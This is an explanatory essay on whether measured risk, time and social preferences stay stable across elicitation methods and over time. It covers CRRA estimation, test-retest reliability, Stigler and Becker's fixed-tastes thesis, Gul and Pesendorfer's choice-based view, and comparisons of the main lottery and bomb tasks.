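# How stable are measured human preferences across elicitation methods and over time?

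## What counts as a stable preference, and how is stability measured?

A preference is a person's ranking of one option against another, such as tea over coffee, or 100 euros today over 110 euros next year. For more than half a century, economists and psychologists have measured preferences with lotteries, payment schedules, games and questionnaires. They use the results to explain why some people save more than others, take up smoking or start a business. Researchers usually treat the measured number as a fact about the person, like height. They can test this by measuring the same person again, on another day or by another method, and they often get a different number. The person may have changed, the two methods may measure different things, or the measurement may be noisy.

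### Preferences and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". It belongs to somebody and involves at least two options, so "coffee is good" does not express a preference. Economists usually add two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, also likes tea at least as much as water.

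People can violate both conditions. Someone asked to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda may have no answer. The standard counterexample to transitivity is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who dislikes sugar is indifferent between each cup and the next but clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

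When a ranking does meet the conditions, a utility function can represent it by assigning each option a number, with larger numbers for preferred options. The online economics text *Utility* gives the example of a person who prefers bananas to oranges and oranges to apples. Their utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 300, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. Shoppers behave as if they did this arithmetic, though nobody supposes that they do it in their heads.

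A ranking alone is not enough for choices that involve chance. A person choosing between a sure orange and a coin flip for a banana or an apple must also consider how much better the banana is. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, worked out how to build a utility function in which the sizes of the gaps between utilities have meaning. In the resulting expected utility theory, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds the products, and picks the option with the highest total.

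### Risk, time and social preference

Economists mostly study three kinds of preference. *Challenges in Research on Preferences and Personality Traits* (Golsteyn and Schildberg-Hörisch, 2017) gives a typical question for each.

- Risk preference is a person's willingness to accept uncertain outcomes. Would you rather have 100 euros for sure, or a 50% chance of 200 euros and otherwise nothing? Both options are worth 100 euros on average, so a person who strictly prefers the sure money is risk averse.
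- Time preference is the weight a person gives to later rewards relative to sooner ones. Would you rather have 100 euros now or 110 euros in one year? If the two seem equally good, and an extra euro is worth about the same to the person at either date, the discount rate is 10% a year.
- Social preference is the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes, to fairness and to returning kindness or harm. The usual test is the dictator game: here is a sum of money, so how much of it will you give to a second person, who has no say in the matter?

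The term "social preference" covers several different preferences. For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) ran the Global Preference Survey with 80,000 people in 76 countries, and scored altruism, returning favours and punishing unfairness separately. They also scored trust, which they concede is at least partly a belief about other people and not a preference.

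Risk preference raises a different problem because economists and psychologists mean different things by it. Economists usually mean a taste for returns that vary more, whether up or down. Psychologists tend to mean a readiness to do rewarding things that could end in harm, such as taking drugs or committing crimes (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018, *Risk Preference*). The instruments differ accordingly. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, sort them into behavioural measures (choices between lotteries, or how far someone pumps up a simulated balloon), propensity measures (are you generally a person who is willing to take risks?) and frequency measures (how many times in the last seven days did you have an alcoholic drink?). Only behavioural measures give everybody the same opportunity to take a risk,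 whereas someone may report little drinking because the nearest bar is an hour away.

Even a simple question about money can measure something other than the intended preference. A person who is short of cash and cannot borrow will take 100 euros now over a larger sum later, however patient they are. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016), in *The Preference Survey Module*, found similar problems when they piloted their questions in 22 countries. Some respondents who had lived through high inflation said they would always take the immediate payment, so the team added a line asking people to assume that prices would stay the same. Some Muslim respondents would not answer a question about a "lottery", so the team changed the word to "random draw".

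### From a choice to a number

The same study shows how a set of choices becomes a score. Participants saw a list of 21 choices, each between a lottery and a sure payment. The lottery was always an even chance of 1,000 points or nothing, while the sure payment rose from 0 points in the top row to 1,000 in the bottom row, in steps of 50. Most people take the lottery in the early rows and switch to the sure payment at some point. The sure payments just before and after the switch bracket their certainty equivalent, the sure amount they value exactly as much as the lottery.

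To compare people across lotteries with different stakes, economists usually convert the certainty equivalent into a parameter. The most common conversion assumes that utility has the form

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r),

with the logarithm of x taking its place when r equals 1. The parameter r is the CRRA coefficient, for "constant relative risk aversion". Zero means risk neutral, a positive value means risk averse and a negative value means risk seeking. The "constant" part is that doubling every prize in a lottery also doubles its certainty equivalent.

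Suppose a person values an even chance of 0 or 100 at 40 for sure. The utility of 40 must then equal half the utility of 100 plus half the utility of 0, and the utility of 0 is zero here. The factor 1/(1−r) cancels, which leaves 40^(1−r) = 0.5 × 100^(1−r), or

(0.4)^(1−r) = 0.5.

Taking logarithms gives 1 − r = ln 0.5 / ln 0.4 ≈ 0.76, so r is about 0.24. A person who values the lottery at 50 has an r of zero, and one who values it at 60 has an r of about −0.36.

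This method narrows r only to a range. Somebody who prefers the lottery to a guaranteed 400 points but prefers a guaranteed 450 points to the lottery could have any r between about 0.13 and 0.24. The estimate also depends on the formula. If people do not follow expected utility theory, or if their utility has another shape, the same switching row corresponds to a different parameter or to none. And because the bottom prize is zero, every positive certainty equivalent gives an r below 1, so no set of answers to this lottery can identify a very cautious person.

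### Same average, same order, same value

"Stable over time" has at least three meanings. The strictest comes from economic theory. According to Golsteyn and Schildberg-Hörisch, it means that a repeated measurement should return the same value if a person's incentives and constraints have not changed, and economists attribute any difference to measurement error. Personality psychologists require only that people keep their rank order, so that the boldest person in a group is still the boldest ten years later, even if everyone has grown more careful. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, recommends that economists adopt something close to this view. The weakest meaning concerns only the group's average.

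The degree of agreement between methods meant to measure the same thing is a separate matter, which psychologists call convergent validity. The invented scores below are certainty equivalents for an even chance of 0 or 100.

| | Price list, January | Price list, June (case A) | Price list, June (case B) | A second method, January and June (case C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
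| Ben | 40 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Chloe | 50 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Dev | 60 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Group average | 45 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| Correlation with price list, January | | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In case A, the average has not moved, but January's scores don't help predict June's. *Temporal stability of risk preference measures* reports this pattern in a laboratory experiment that tested people on two dates and found remarkable stability in the aggregate but instability in individuals. Random errors cancel out when averaged over a group, so a steady average is weak evidence about any one member.

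In Case B, everyone keeps the same rank, but every score changes. Mata and colleagues compare this with intelligence. People keep their rank among others their age for decades, even though their reasoning and memory decline in old age and get worse after a single night of poor sleep.

For case C, suppose that the price list also gives each person the same score in June as in January. Each method is then perfectly stable over time, but the two methods' scores are unrelated to each other. A researcher would have to use both methods to discover this.

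Most studies summarise stability with correlations, which can overstate or understate it. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, construct two examples. In one, people choose how many of 100 boxes to collect. Each box earns money, but one hides a bomb, and collecting it wipes out all earnings. A risk-neutral person would take 50 boxes. Half the group takes 60 and the other half 70, so all of them are risk seeking. The same people then choose from a menu of lotteries, where the 60-box half picks a cautious option and the 70-box half a slightly less cautious one. The rank correlation between the two tasks is 1, although every person is risk seeking in the first and risk averse in the second.

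Their other example shows the opposite. Everyone has a fixed r and makes no mistakes, but the two tasks have coarse steps in different places. The first task separates people with an r of 0.80 from those at 0.95 and 1.10, and the second separates those at 1.10 from the rest. If only one person in a large group has an r of 0.80, nearly everyone gives the same answer in the first task, and the correlation between the tasks falls towards zero even though nobody's preferences have changed. For this reason, Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students four risk tasks and checked whether the ranges of r implied by each person's choices overlapped.

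### What goes into a score

Reliability is the share of the variance in a measure that is not random error. If scores in a group have a variance of 100 and 20 of that is noise, the reliability is 0.8. Researchers can't observe the noise directly, so they usually estimate reliability by giving people the same measure twice and correlating the two sets of scores, which gives the test-retest correlation. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, cite the customary standards of at least 0.8 for a retest after one or two weeks and at least 0.5 for the correlation between different measures of the same thing.

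Preference tasks can fall well short of that. Falk and colleagues had 44 people repeat their 2016 experiments after one week, and the correlation between the two rounds was 0.35 for risk taking and 0.67 for time discounting. With so few people, the risk-taking result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6, but not with one of 0.8.

A test-retest correlation equals the reliability only if nothing but noise differs between the two dates. That assumption may be fair over a week, but not over ten years. Bagaïni and colleagues therefore examine many different intervals. Random error lowers the correlation by the same amount at every interval, while real change lowers it further as the interval grows, so the shape of the decline helps to distinguish them.

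It is useful to write a person's score as a sum of four parts:

score = lasting trait + method effect + occasion effect + random error.

The trait is what the researcher wants to measure. The method effect is what a particular way of asking consistently adds to a particular person's answers. For example, one person always switches near the middle of a list, and another treats any task that involves a bomb as a game. The occasion effect is the influence of things like mood, an unpaid bill or a bad night on all of that day's answers. Random error is everything else, such as a slip of the mouse. This scheme simplifies the multimethod latent state–trait models that Tinhof and Mayer (2025) set out for personality research in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*. Their full model also allows for method effects that vary by occasion.

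Suppose the variance in a preference score totals 100 points, of which the trait contributes 40, the method 25, the occasion 15 and random error 20. Suppose also that these parts are unrelated, that two methods have the same proportions, and that occasion effects, such as a bad day, are the same for both methods. The correlation between two scores is then the share of variance they have in common.

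| Two scores from | Parts in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, same sitting | Trait, method, occasion | 0.80 |
| Same method, different days | Trait, method | 0.65 |
| Different methods, same day | Trait, occasion | 0.55 |
| Different methods, different days | Trait | 0.40 |

When a researcher repeats one task after a month and gets 0.65, more than a third of that figure comes from people's stable reaction to the task, so the researcher may overestimate how stable the preference is. Only the bottom row isolates the trait, and few studies collect the data needed to calculate it.

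### Why neither assumption can be tested alone

Comparing methods also requires assuming procedure invariance, which means that logically equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference, just as a person's weight should not depend on the brand of the scale. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2012; first published in 1990) identifies this as a basic assumption of models of rational choice.

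Suppose a woman's price list implies an r of 0.2 in January and her choice in the bomb task implies 0.7 in June. She may have become more cautious. The bomb task may bring out a different attitude from the price list, and would have done so in January too. Or she may have one fixed preference that both tasks would reveal, but she made a mistake. Holzmeister and Stefan argue that no test can examine preference stability or procedure invariance in isolation. We can conclude that her preference changed only if we assume that the two tasks are equivalent, and that the tasks are not equivalent only if we assume that her preference stayed the same.

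Giving her the price list both times requires a different assumption, that the list works the same way on both dates. It may not, because by June she may remember her earlier answers or have learned how such lists work. If her score stays the same, the method effect alone could be responsible.

The problem is less serious in practice than in principle, because some of these assumptions are much easier to accept than others. When someone completes two tasks in one 40-minute session, their underlying preference is unlikely to have changed in between, so a mismatch larger than noise would produce is mainly evidence against procedure invariance. When two different methods are used five years apart, the preference could plausibly have changed, so a mismatch alone doesn't show which assumption failed.

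Holzmeister and Stefan borrow a point from the economist Amartya Sen that choices, unlike statements, can contradict each other only under a theory of what they should have in common. Someone who is daring in a game and careful with savings is therefore inconsistent only if a single risk parameter, r, is supposed to govern both choices. The psychologist Paul Slovic goes further in *The construction of preference* (1995), asking in what sense preferences exist if different procedures produce different orderings.

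Researchers can do better by having the same people complete at least two methods on at least two occasions. Tinhof and Mayer's full model needs this design, with two or more indicators for each method and generally 300 to 500 participants. It can then estimate separately how much of the variance is stable over time, how much is specific to a method and how much is specific to the occasion. Researchers must still pick a reference method, however. The trait is defined by that method, and lasting departures from it count as method effects. For risk preference, this choice is contested, since many economists would pick the lottery and many psychologists the self-rating.

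## Why does economics treat preferences as stable?

Economists treat stable preferences mainly as a working assumption. Its best-known defence, George Stigler and Gary Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), does not rest on retesting people's preferences. The title is Latin for "there is no arguing about tastes", which people usually take as advice to drop a dispute once it comes down to taste. Stigler and Becker instead propose that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

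Stigler and Becker claim that tastes do not change capriciously over time or differ importantly between people. On this view, if one household saves and its neighbour doesn't, or a man starts buying records at forty, the economist must look for a difference in prices or incomes, where "price" includes the value of a person's time and the effect of skill. Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove these claims directly. They ask readers to judge them by whether they give more useful explanations than simply saying that tastes differ, and they apply them only to widespread or persistent behaviour.

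Stigler and Becker accept in a footnote that stable preferences imply a discount rate of zero, which means no time preference. They add that they know of no significant behaviour that time preference or differences in taste have helped to explain. Taken literally, a discount rate of zero would leave a questionnaire on patience with nothing to measure. They leave out risk aversion, except to criticise the ad hoc assumptions in its literature. Economists who measure preferences have mostly dropped the claim that everyone's are alike. The literature review in *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?*, a study of rural Thailand, cites one test of Stigler and Becker's proposal in which risk attitudes were stable over time but differed between people.

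### Growing to like music without a change of taste

The economist Alfred Marshall remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain this apparent change in taste while assuming that the taste itself stays constant.

On their account, people use concert tickets and hours beside the record player to produce "music appreciation", and they get their utility from that rather than from the tickets or hours themselves. The utility function U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else the person enjoys, stays the same for life.

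Producing appreciation takes time, t, and skill, S:

M = M(t, S).

More of either yields more appreciation, and a skilled listener gets more out of an extra hour than a novice does. Skill comes from education, E, and from past listening, so at age j

S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j).

Nobody sells appreciation in a shop, but it still costs something to make. Stigler and Becker call this cost its shadow price, π, and show that

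π = w / MP − A,

where w is the hourly wage the listener gives up, MP is the extra appreciation that one more hour produces, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save later by building skill.

Suppose a woman of twenty earns 20 euros an hour and gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of music. If that unit also saves her 5 euros' worth of time in later years, its price is 15 euros. At thirty she gets two units from an hour, so each takes 10 euros' worth of time, and if each saves her 4 euros' worth later, the price is 6 euros. She consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper relative to everything else, although U has not changed. The future saving shrinks as she ages because she has fewer years left to use the skill, and this pushes the price up. Stigler and Becker expect the growth in skill to outweigh this effect at young ages, and for simplicity they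 assume that the price falls throughout life.

A lower price leads to more appreciation but may not lead to more hours of listening, because a skilled listener needs less time for the same enjoyment. Whether the hours rise depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand grows when the price falls by 1%. Suppose she starts at 10 hours a month and her skill then doubles, which halves the price if we leave A aside.

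| Elasticity of demand for appreciation | Units of appreciation a month, before and after | Hours of listening a month, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, then 14 | 10, then 7 |
| 1 | 10, then 20 | 10, then 10 |
| 2 | 10, then 40 | 10, then 20 |

Her hours rise only when the elasticity is above 1. Stigler and Becker expected this to surprise readers, who tend to associate a growing attachment with demand that hardly responds to price.

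### Heroin, habits and advertising

Stigler and Becker apply the same model in reverse to heroin. Users want euphoria, and each dose lowers their capacity to get it from later doses. If that capacity halves, each unit of euphoria takes twice as much heroin and so costs twice as much. With a price elasticity of demand for euphoria of 0.5, the user ends up with about 29% less euphoria and takes about 41% more heroin. Stigler and Becker argue that use grows because the demand for euphoria was inelastic to begin with, whereas the usual account is that addiction makes demand inelastic. They infer that taxing such a drug, or jailing its dealers, will barely reduce use by addicts and will mainly take money from them.

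Habit, in their view, saves the cost of making decisions. Suppose a shopper spends C comparing prices and finds a store that charges p, and the gap between that store's price and the best available one then grows by a fraction δ of p with each purchase. It is cheapest to compare prices once every √(2C/δp) purchases. With a search cost of 10 euros, a price of 50 euros and a δ of 1%, that is about every sixth purchase. Between searches, the shopper keeps returning to the same store and appears to be buying out of habit. Similarly, old people may adapt less than young people to a lasting change because they have fewer years in which to benefit from learning new ways.

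Advertising is the hardest case for this approach. John Kenneth Galbraith argued that advertising creates new wants. Stigler and Becker answer that an advertisement changes what buyers believe they get from a product, whether or not the belief is true. If people want prestige, and an advertisement persuades them that a certain ring confers more of it, each unit of prestige becomes cheaper. This keeps the utility function constant, but only by counting even a false belief as a fall in price.

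### What the assumption is for

Suppose a government raises the tax on cigarettes and sales fall by 8%. If smokers' tastes may also have changed that month, we can't tell how much of the fall the tax caused. If sales had risen instead, a change in tastes could have explained that too. Stigler and Becker complain that economists use changes of taste as "a convenient crutch" when an analysis gets stuck. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, a study of how people gamble, raises the same worry about prediction, because without stable utility a change in behaviour could come from the setting, the preference or both.

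This is a good reason to hold tastes constant within an analysis, but a much weaker reason to think they stay constant for life, because the cigarette example only assumes that they stay the same for the months around the tax rise.

Economists usually call a policy an improvement if it gives people more of what they prefer, so they need to know people's preferences to judge welfare. *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (2009) describes tastes as intractable, but also as indispensable because acceptable arrangements have to reflect a compromise between people's competing preferences.

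Suppose a farmer's harvest is equally likely to be worth 100 or 50, and an insurance scheme offers her a guaranteed 70 instead, a little below the average of 75. If her CRRA coefficient is 2, the uncertain harvest is worth about 67 to her, so the scheme makes her better off. If it is 0.5, the harvest is worth about 73 to her, so the scheme makes her worse off. If she scores 2 in spring and 0.5 in autumn, an economist who attributes the difference to noise can average the two scores or measure again. But if both scores are accurate, the scheme is good for her by her spring preferences and bad for her by her autumn ones, and someone has to decide which preferences to use when evaluating it.

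### Preferences as summaries of choices

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer of Princeton defend the standard theory in another way, by denying that it concerns the mind at all. Their essay *The Case for Mindless Economics* (written in 2005 and published in a 2008 collection) responds to neuroeconomists, who hold that psychological and physiological evidence can count for or against economic models. Neuroeconomists also want to base welfare on "true utility", meaning what makes people happy, instead of on the utility that accounts for their choices. The essay still leaves room for psychology as a source of ideas, as the economics blog Noahpinion notes in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015).

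The slides for Gul and Pesendorfer's talk *The Idea of Neuroeconomics* compare two statements about risk aversion. One attributes much of it to fear, and fear to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. The other defines a risk-averse person as someone with a concave utility function, which means that each extra euro adds less utility than the one before. Gul and Pesendorfer say the discipline determines which is truer, because the two statements use the same words for different things. They argue that an economic model assumes nothing about the brain, so a brain scan cannot refute it. Econlib (2006) accepts the logic, agreeing that no study of cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but objects that economics and psychology are not nearly as far apart as cats and prime numbers.

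Psychology may still enter economics through choices. The slides give the example of David Kreps's 1979 work on people who like to keep their options open. In ordinary demand theory, a menu is worth as much as the best item on it. But a woman who has entered a lottery may want an expensive car if she wins and no car if she loses. Before the draw, she prefers a menu with both options to one with either alone. Kreps defined the taste for flexibility by choices like hers and worked out which patterns of choice it implies.

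The slides are more critical of a model by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people compare what they get with a reference point and feel any shortfall as a loss. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the model allows exactly the choices that some complete ranking could produce, whether or not the ranking is transitive. So the feelings of loss change which choices are possible only by allowing rankings that put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Kőszegi and Rabin answer that psychology should determine which losses go into the model, and this restriction narrows the range of choices it allows.

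Kőszegi and Rabin's *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* gives another example. After six heads in a row, someone arranges to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails in a row, she does the opposite. If she suffers from the gambler's fallacy and thinks the other side is "due", she evidently likes blueberries more. An economist who assumes she just likes betting on changes in coin flips can't tell which berry she prefers. Inferring her preference from her choices therefore requires a theory of how she thinks, including her mistakes.

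Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, make the general case against Gul and Pesendorfer's essay. They object to its rule that only choices count as evidence, since every science finds new things to observe as its instruments improve. They also reject the idea that a theory's content is only what it implies about choices, noting that archaeologists dig up pots but have theories about how people lived. They side with Gul and Pesendorfer against reducing economics to brain physiology, because beliefs and desires can be real even if economists don't describe them neuron by neuron. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because parts of its content would not show up in any choice procedure.

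If a preference only summarises choices, it is stable when the same ranking keeps fitting the person's choices. On this view, self-ratings of risk taking don't count as evidence, although Bagaïni and colleagues found them more stable over time than behavioural measures. A summary of January's choices also gives no reason to expect the same choices in June. An economist who expects this must assume that something about the person lasts, which is the kind of claim Gul and Pesendorfer set out to avoid.

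Their position on welfare is harder to refute because they treat the economist's notion of welfare as a definition, which can be replaced but not disproved. But that definition doesn't settle whether insurance would benefit the farmer who would accept it in spring and refuse it in autumn. Bernheim (2008) describes a replacement, developed with Antonio Rangel, that still defines welfare by choice but is meant to cover people whose choices do not fit the standard model.

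### Stability with room for change

Schildberg-Hörisch concludes from the evidence that risk preferences are persistent and moderately stable, but not as stable as neoclassical theory requires. In her framework, a person's preference parameter is a distribution rather than a single number. Its mean is fairly stable, and the remaining variation is partly systematic. The mean may shift as people age or after a shock such as an economic crisis or a natural catastrophe. Emotions, stress and depleted self-control can shift the parameter temporarily.

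So a man might average an r of 0.5 at thirty, score 0.7 in a stressful week, and average 0.8 at seventy. This fits her definition as long as he roughly keeps his rank among other people.

Her position is closer to Stigler and Becker's than it first appears, because both allow behaviour to vary systematically with circumstances. But she lets circumstances alter the preference itself, while Stigler and Becker let them alter only prices, incomes and skills. Dorlöchter, in *Risk preferences and economic shocks*, similarly asks whether personal experience changes people's willingness to take risks or their perception of the risks. An investor who sells all her shares after a crash may just think that another crash is likely. A researcher can test this by offering her a lottery with stated odds, such as a coin flip. If her certainty equivalent for the coin flip has also dropped, a more pessimistic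 view of the stock market can't be the whole explanation.

The amended definition is imprecise. A preference whose mean is "significantly but less than perfectly stable" could have a test-retest correlation of 0.3 or 0.8, which would justify very different amounts of confidence in a single measurement. A researcher therefore has to name a threshold before a result can count against the definition.

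### Can any result count against fixed tastes?

Critics can fairly ask whether Stigler and Becker's assumption is about the world at all, because a defender can explain any change in behaviour by inventing a stock of skill, a hidden price or a belief that changed first. Some of these, such as euphoric capital, have never been observed. Economists have kept extending the method. For example, Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, models virtue as a form of human capital, a tool rather than a taste. The same method works easily for risk. In the gambling study, participants' risk aversion changed with the way their wealth grew, which looks like an unstable preference, but the study treats it as a stable preference for growing wealth over time, under different circumstances. Statistical models can also protect the assumption from contrary evidence. Crawford and De Rock (2013) point out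 that a theory combined with unobserved errors can accommodate any set of observations.

A fixed ranking does rule out some combinations of choices, however, as long as the options and prices can be observed. Suppose apples cost 1 euro and bananas 2 euros, and a shopper spends 10 euros on 2 apples and 4 bananas. She could have had 4 apples and 2 bananas for 8 euros, so she must prefer what she bought. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends 10 euros on 4 apples and 2 bananas, when the first basket would have cost her 8. This purchase implies the opposite preference, and no single ranking on which more fruit is better can produce both. Quah gives the general condition that choices that fit one utility function never form a cycle of this kind. Crawford and De Rock describe methods that work directly from such conditions instead of starting with an equation and an error term.

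A determined defender of stable preferences could still say that the shopper's skill with apples had changed. Stigler and Becker answer that explanations based on prices and incomes are far more constrained than those based on tastes, because demand must fall when a price rises. They also say that their view might be contradicted if behaviour stayed the same while prices and incomes changed. Their account of habit weakens this test because it can explain why people ignore small or temporary changes, but not why they would ignore large and permanent ones.

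Their treatment of addiction gives a sharper test. Economists can separately estimate the elasticity of demand from how consumption responds to changes in the price of records or heroin. When use grows over time, elastic demand suggests that a skill is accumulating, while inelastic demand suggests that a capacity is wearing out. The test works only if someone also measures the skill. If people spend more hours listening to music, a test shows that their ear for it has improved, and their demand is inelastic, then the explanation for music is wrong. Without that measurement, a defender could reclassify music as a harmful addiction.

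The critics' objection therefore holds for the general hypothesis but not for particular models that measure the constraint independently. Stigler and Becker partly concede this by calling their hypothesis "trivial", since it amounts to advice to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. Following that advice may lead to good research, but the advice is not evidence that a given person's preferences are stable.

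### What each version allows

Experiments test the assumption more strictly than markets do, because the researcher fixes the prizes, odds and dates. Even so, a weak test-retest correlation is not enough to refute any version of the assumption, since random error alone could produce it. The table compares what each position implies for differences too large to be random error. The column for personal fixed tastes gives the common textbook position, which keeps Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are stable over time but drops their claim that people share the same tastes.

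| Measured result | One fixed taste for everyone (Stigler and Becker) | A fixed taste for each person | A summary of choices (Gul and Pesendorfer) | A steady rank (Schildberg-Hörisch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people in identical circumstances have different values of r | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Everybody's r rises with age | Allowed only if prices, incomes or skills explain it | Allowed only if prices, incomes or skills explain it | Allowed if the model includes age | Allowed |
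| People swap ranks within a month, though nothing else has changed | Ruled out | Ruled out | One ranking cannot fit both dates | Ruled out if the swaps are widespread |
| Two lottery tasks an hour apart give one person different values of r | Ruled out | Ruled out | One value of r cannot fit both tasks | Not covered |

Schildberg-Hörisch's definition covers stability across dates, not methods, so it applies to the bottom row only if one also assumes procedure invariance. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept a mismatch there by replacing the formula that contains r, or by treating the two tasks as different kinds of option. The other two positions can explain a mismatch almost only by learning, since little else could change the answers within an hour. Under Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, people find out what they want through practice, so the first task may have taught the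 participant something. A researcher can check for this by varying the order of the tasks.

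## Do different tasks give the same person the same risk preference?

Different tasks usually give different measures of the same person's risk preference. People who take more risk than others in one task tend to take a little more in another, but the correlation is so weak that a person's score on one task poorly predicts their score on the next. This may be partly because the tasks involve very different activities.

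### What participants do in each task

Holzmeister and Stefan gave their 198 students four of the most common tasks. They scaled the prizes so that a risk-neutral person could expect about 12 euros from each.

- The certainty-equivalent list works like Falk and colleagues' list of 21 choices, but has nine rows. The lottery pays 5 or 15 euros with equal chances, and the sure payment rises from 5 to 15 euros in steps of 1.25.
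- The Holt-Laury list, which Charles Holt and Susan Laury introduced in 2002, has ten rows, each with two lotteries. Option A pays 10 or 8 euros, and option B pays 19.25 or 0.50. Both options have a 10% chance of their higher prize in the top row, 20% in the next, and so on up to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person takes A four times and then switches to B, while a cautious person switches later.
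- The Eckel-Grossman menu has six lotteries, and the participant picks one. A coin flip then decides between its two prizes. The top lottery pays 9 euros either way, and the gap between the prizes widens down the menu.
- The bomb task shows 100 boxes, each worth 50 cents. The computer collects one box a second until the participant presses Stop, and only then reveals whether the bomb was among them and has wiped out the earnings.

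Each student did the four tasks in a random order. Only one task, chosen at random, paid out, so students couldn't balance a gamble in one task with caution in another. The software also allowed only one switch between the options in each list.

Psychologists often use a balloon instead of boxes. Each pump earns more money but also makes the balloon more likely to burst. A risk-neutral person should stop about halfway, but Crosetto (2025) points out in *Eliciting risk attitudes* that participants do not know enough about the odds to work this out. Someone who stops early may dislike risk or may expect the balloon to burst soon.

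The quickest method is to ask people how willing they are to take risks in general, usually on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10. Longer questionnaires ask how likely they would be to do specific things, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet or putting 10% of their income into an investment fund. These questions are closer to everyday life than the task with a bomb hidden in a box, but researchers can't convert a 7 out of 10 into a value of r.

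### One person in four tasks

The person in the earlier example, who values an even chance of 0 or 100 euros at 40 euros for sure, has an r of about 0.24. If that number describes her attitude to risk, it should also predict her choices in the other tasks. The table shows the six lotteries on the menu and what each would be worth to her.

| Lottery | Prizes, equally likely (euros) | Average (euros) | Value to her (euros) |
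|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 or 9 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 7.50 or 12 | 9.75 | 9.69 |
| 3 | 6 or 15 | 10.50 | 10.26 |
| 4 | 4.50 or 18 | 11.25 | 10.72 |
| 5 | 3 or 21 | 12.00 | 11.05 |
| 6 | 0 or 24 | 12.00 | 9.64 |

She should choose lottery 5. Lottery 6 has the same average, but the chance of getting nothing puts her off.

In the bomb task, collecting k boxes gives her a (100 − k)% chance of k times 50 cents. Her expected utility is therefore proportional to

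(100 − k) × k^(1−r).

Each extra box adds to the prize but lowers the chance of getting it. The two effects balance when

k / (100 − k) = 1 − r.

With r at 0.24, the right-hand side is 0.76, so she should stop at about 43 boxes. The same calculation gives her predicted answers on the two lists.

| Task | What she should do | Values of r that fit this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent list | Take the lottery until the sure payment reaches 10 euros | 0 to 0.93 |
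| Holt-Laury list | Take option A five times, then B | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| Eckel-Grossman menu | Choose lottery 5 | 0 to 0.42 |
| Bomb task | Collect 43 boxes | 0.23 to 0.26 |

All four ranges contain 0.24, so these answers are consistent. But some ranges are very wide. On the certainty-equivalent list, for example, a nearly risk-neutral person and a very cautious one would switch in the same row.

If she collects 60 boxes instead, k / (100 − k) is 1.5 and r is −0.5, which makes her risk seeking. Someone with that r would choose lottery 6 from the menu, so if she chose lottery 5, no single value of r fits both choices. A slow reaction is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because she would have had to press Stop 17 seconds late.

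### Early contradictions

Researchers noticed such mismatches long before the bomb task existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists proposed measuring risk preference with auctions. Suppose you bid for an object worth 10 euros to you, and a computer bids a random amount between 0 and 10. If you win, you pay your own bid. A higher bid makes you more likely to win but leaves you less profit. A risk-neutral person bids 5, and someone with a CRRA coefficient of r bids 10 / (2 − r). More cautious people therefore bid more, and the woman with an r of 0.24 should bid about 5.70.

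In another method, participants price a lottery ticket. Each participant owns a ticket and names the lowest amount she would sell it for, and the experimenter then draws a random offer. If the offer is higher than her price, she sells the ticket for the amount offered. Otherwise she keeps it. She does best by naming what the ticket is worth to her, so a low price indicates caution.

In 2000, Isaac and James had the same people do both tasks and found that the two methods ranked them differently by how cautious they were. One of the correlations was −0.33, meaning that people who looked more cautious by one method tended to look less cautious by the other. Holzmeister and Stefan give this as the lowest of about 90 such correlations in the literature they review. In 2005, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe added a second type of auction, in which the price rises on a clock, and compared the methods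 without assuming a particular utility function. The methods still disagreed, so an ill-fitting formula for r was probably not the cause.

The negative correlation may be a method effect, caused by some people's habit of naming high numbers. Someone with that habit would look cautious when bidding and risk-seeking when selling.

### Forty minutes, four answers

Students completed Holzmeister and Stefan's four tasks in one session of about 40 minutes. Unlike the auctions, which required some strategic thinking, these tasks are simple and do not involve an opponent. The rank correlations between tasks were still low, though all positive, ranging from 0.22 to 0.37.

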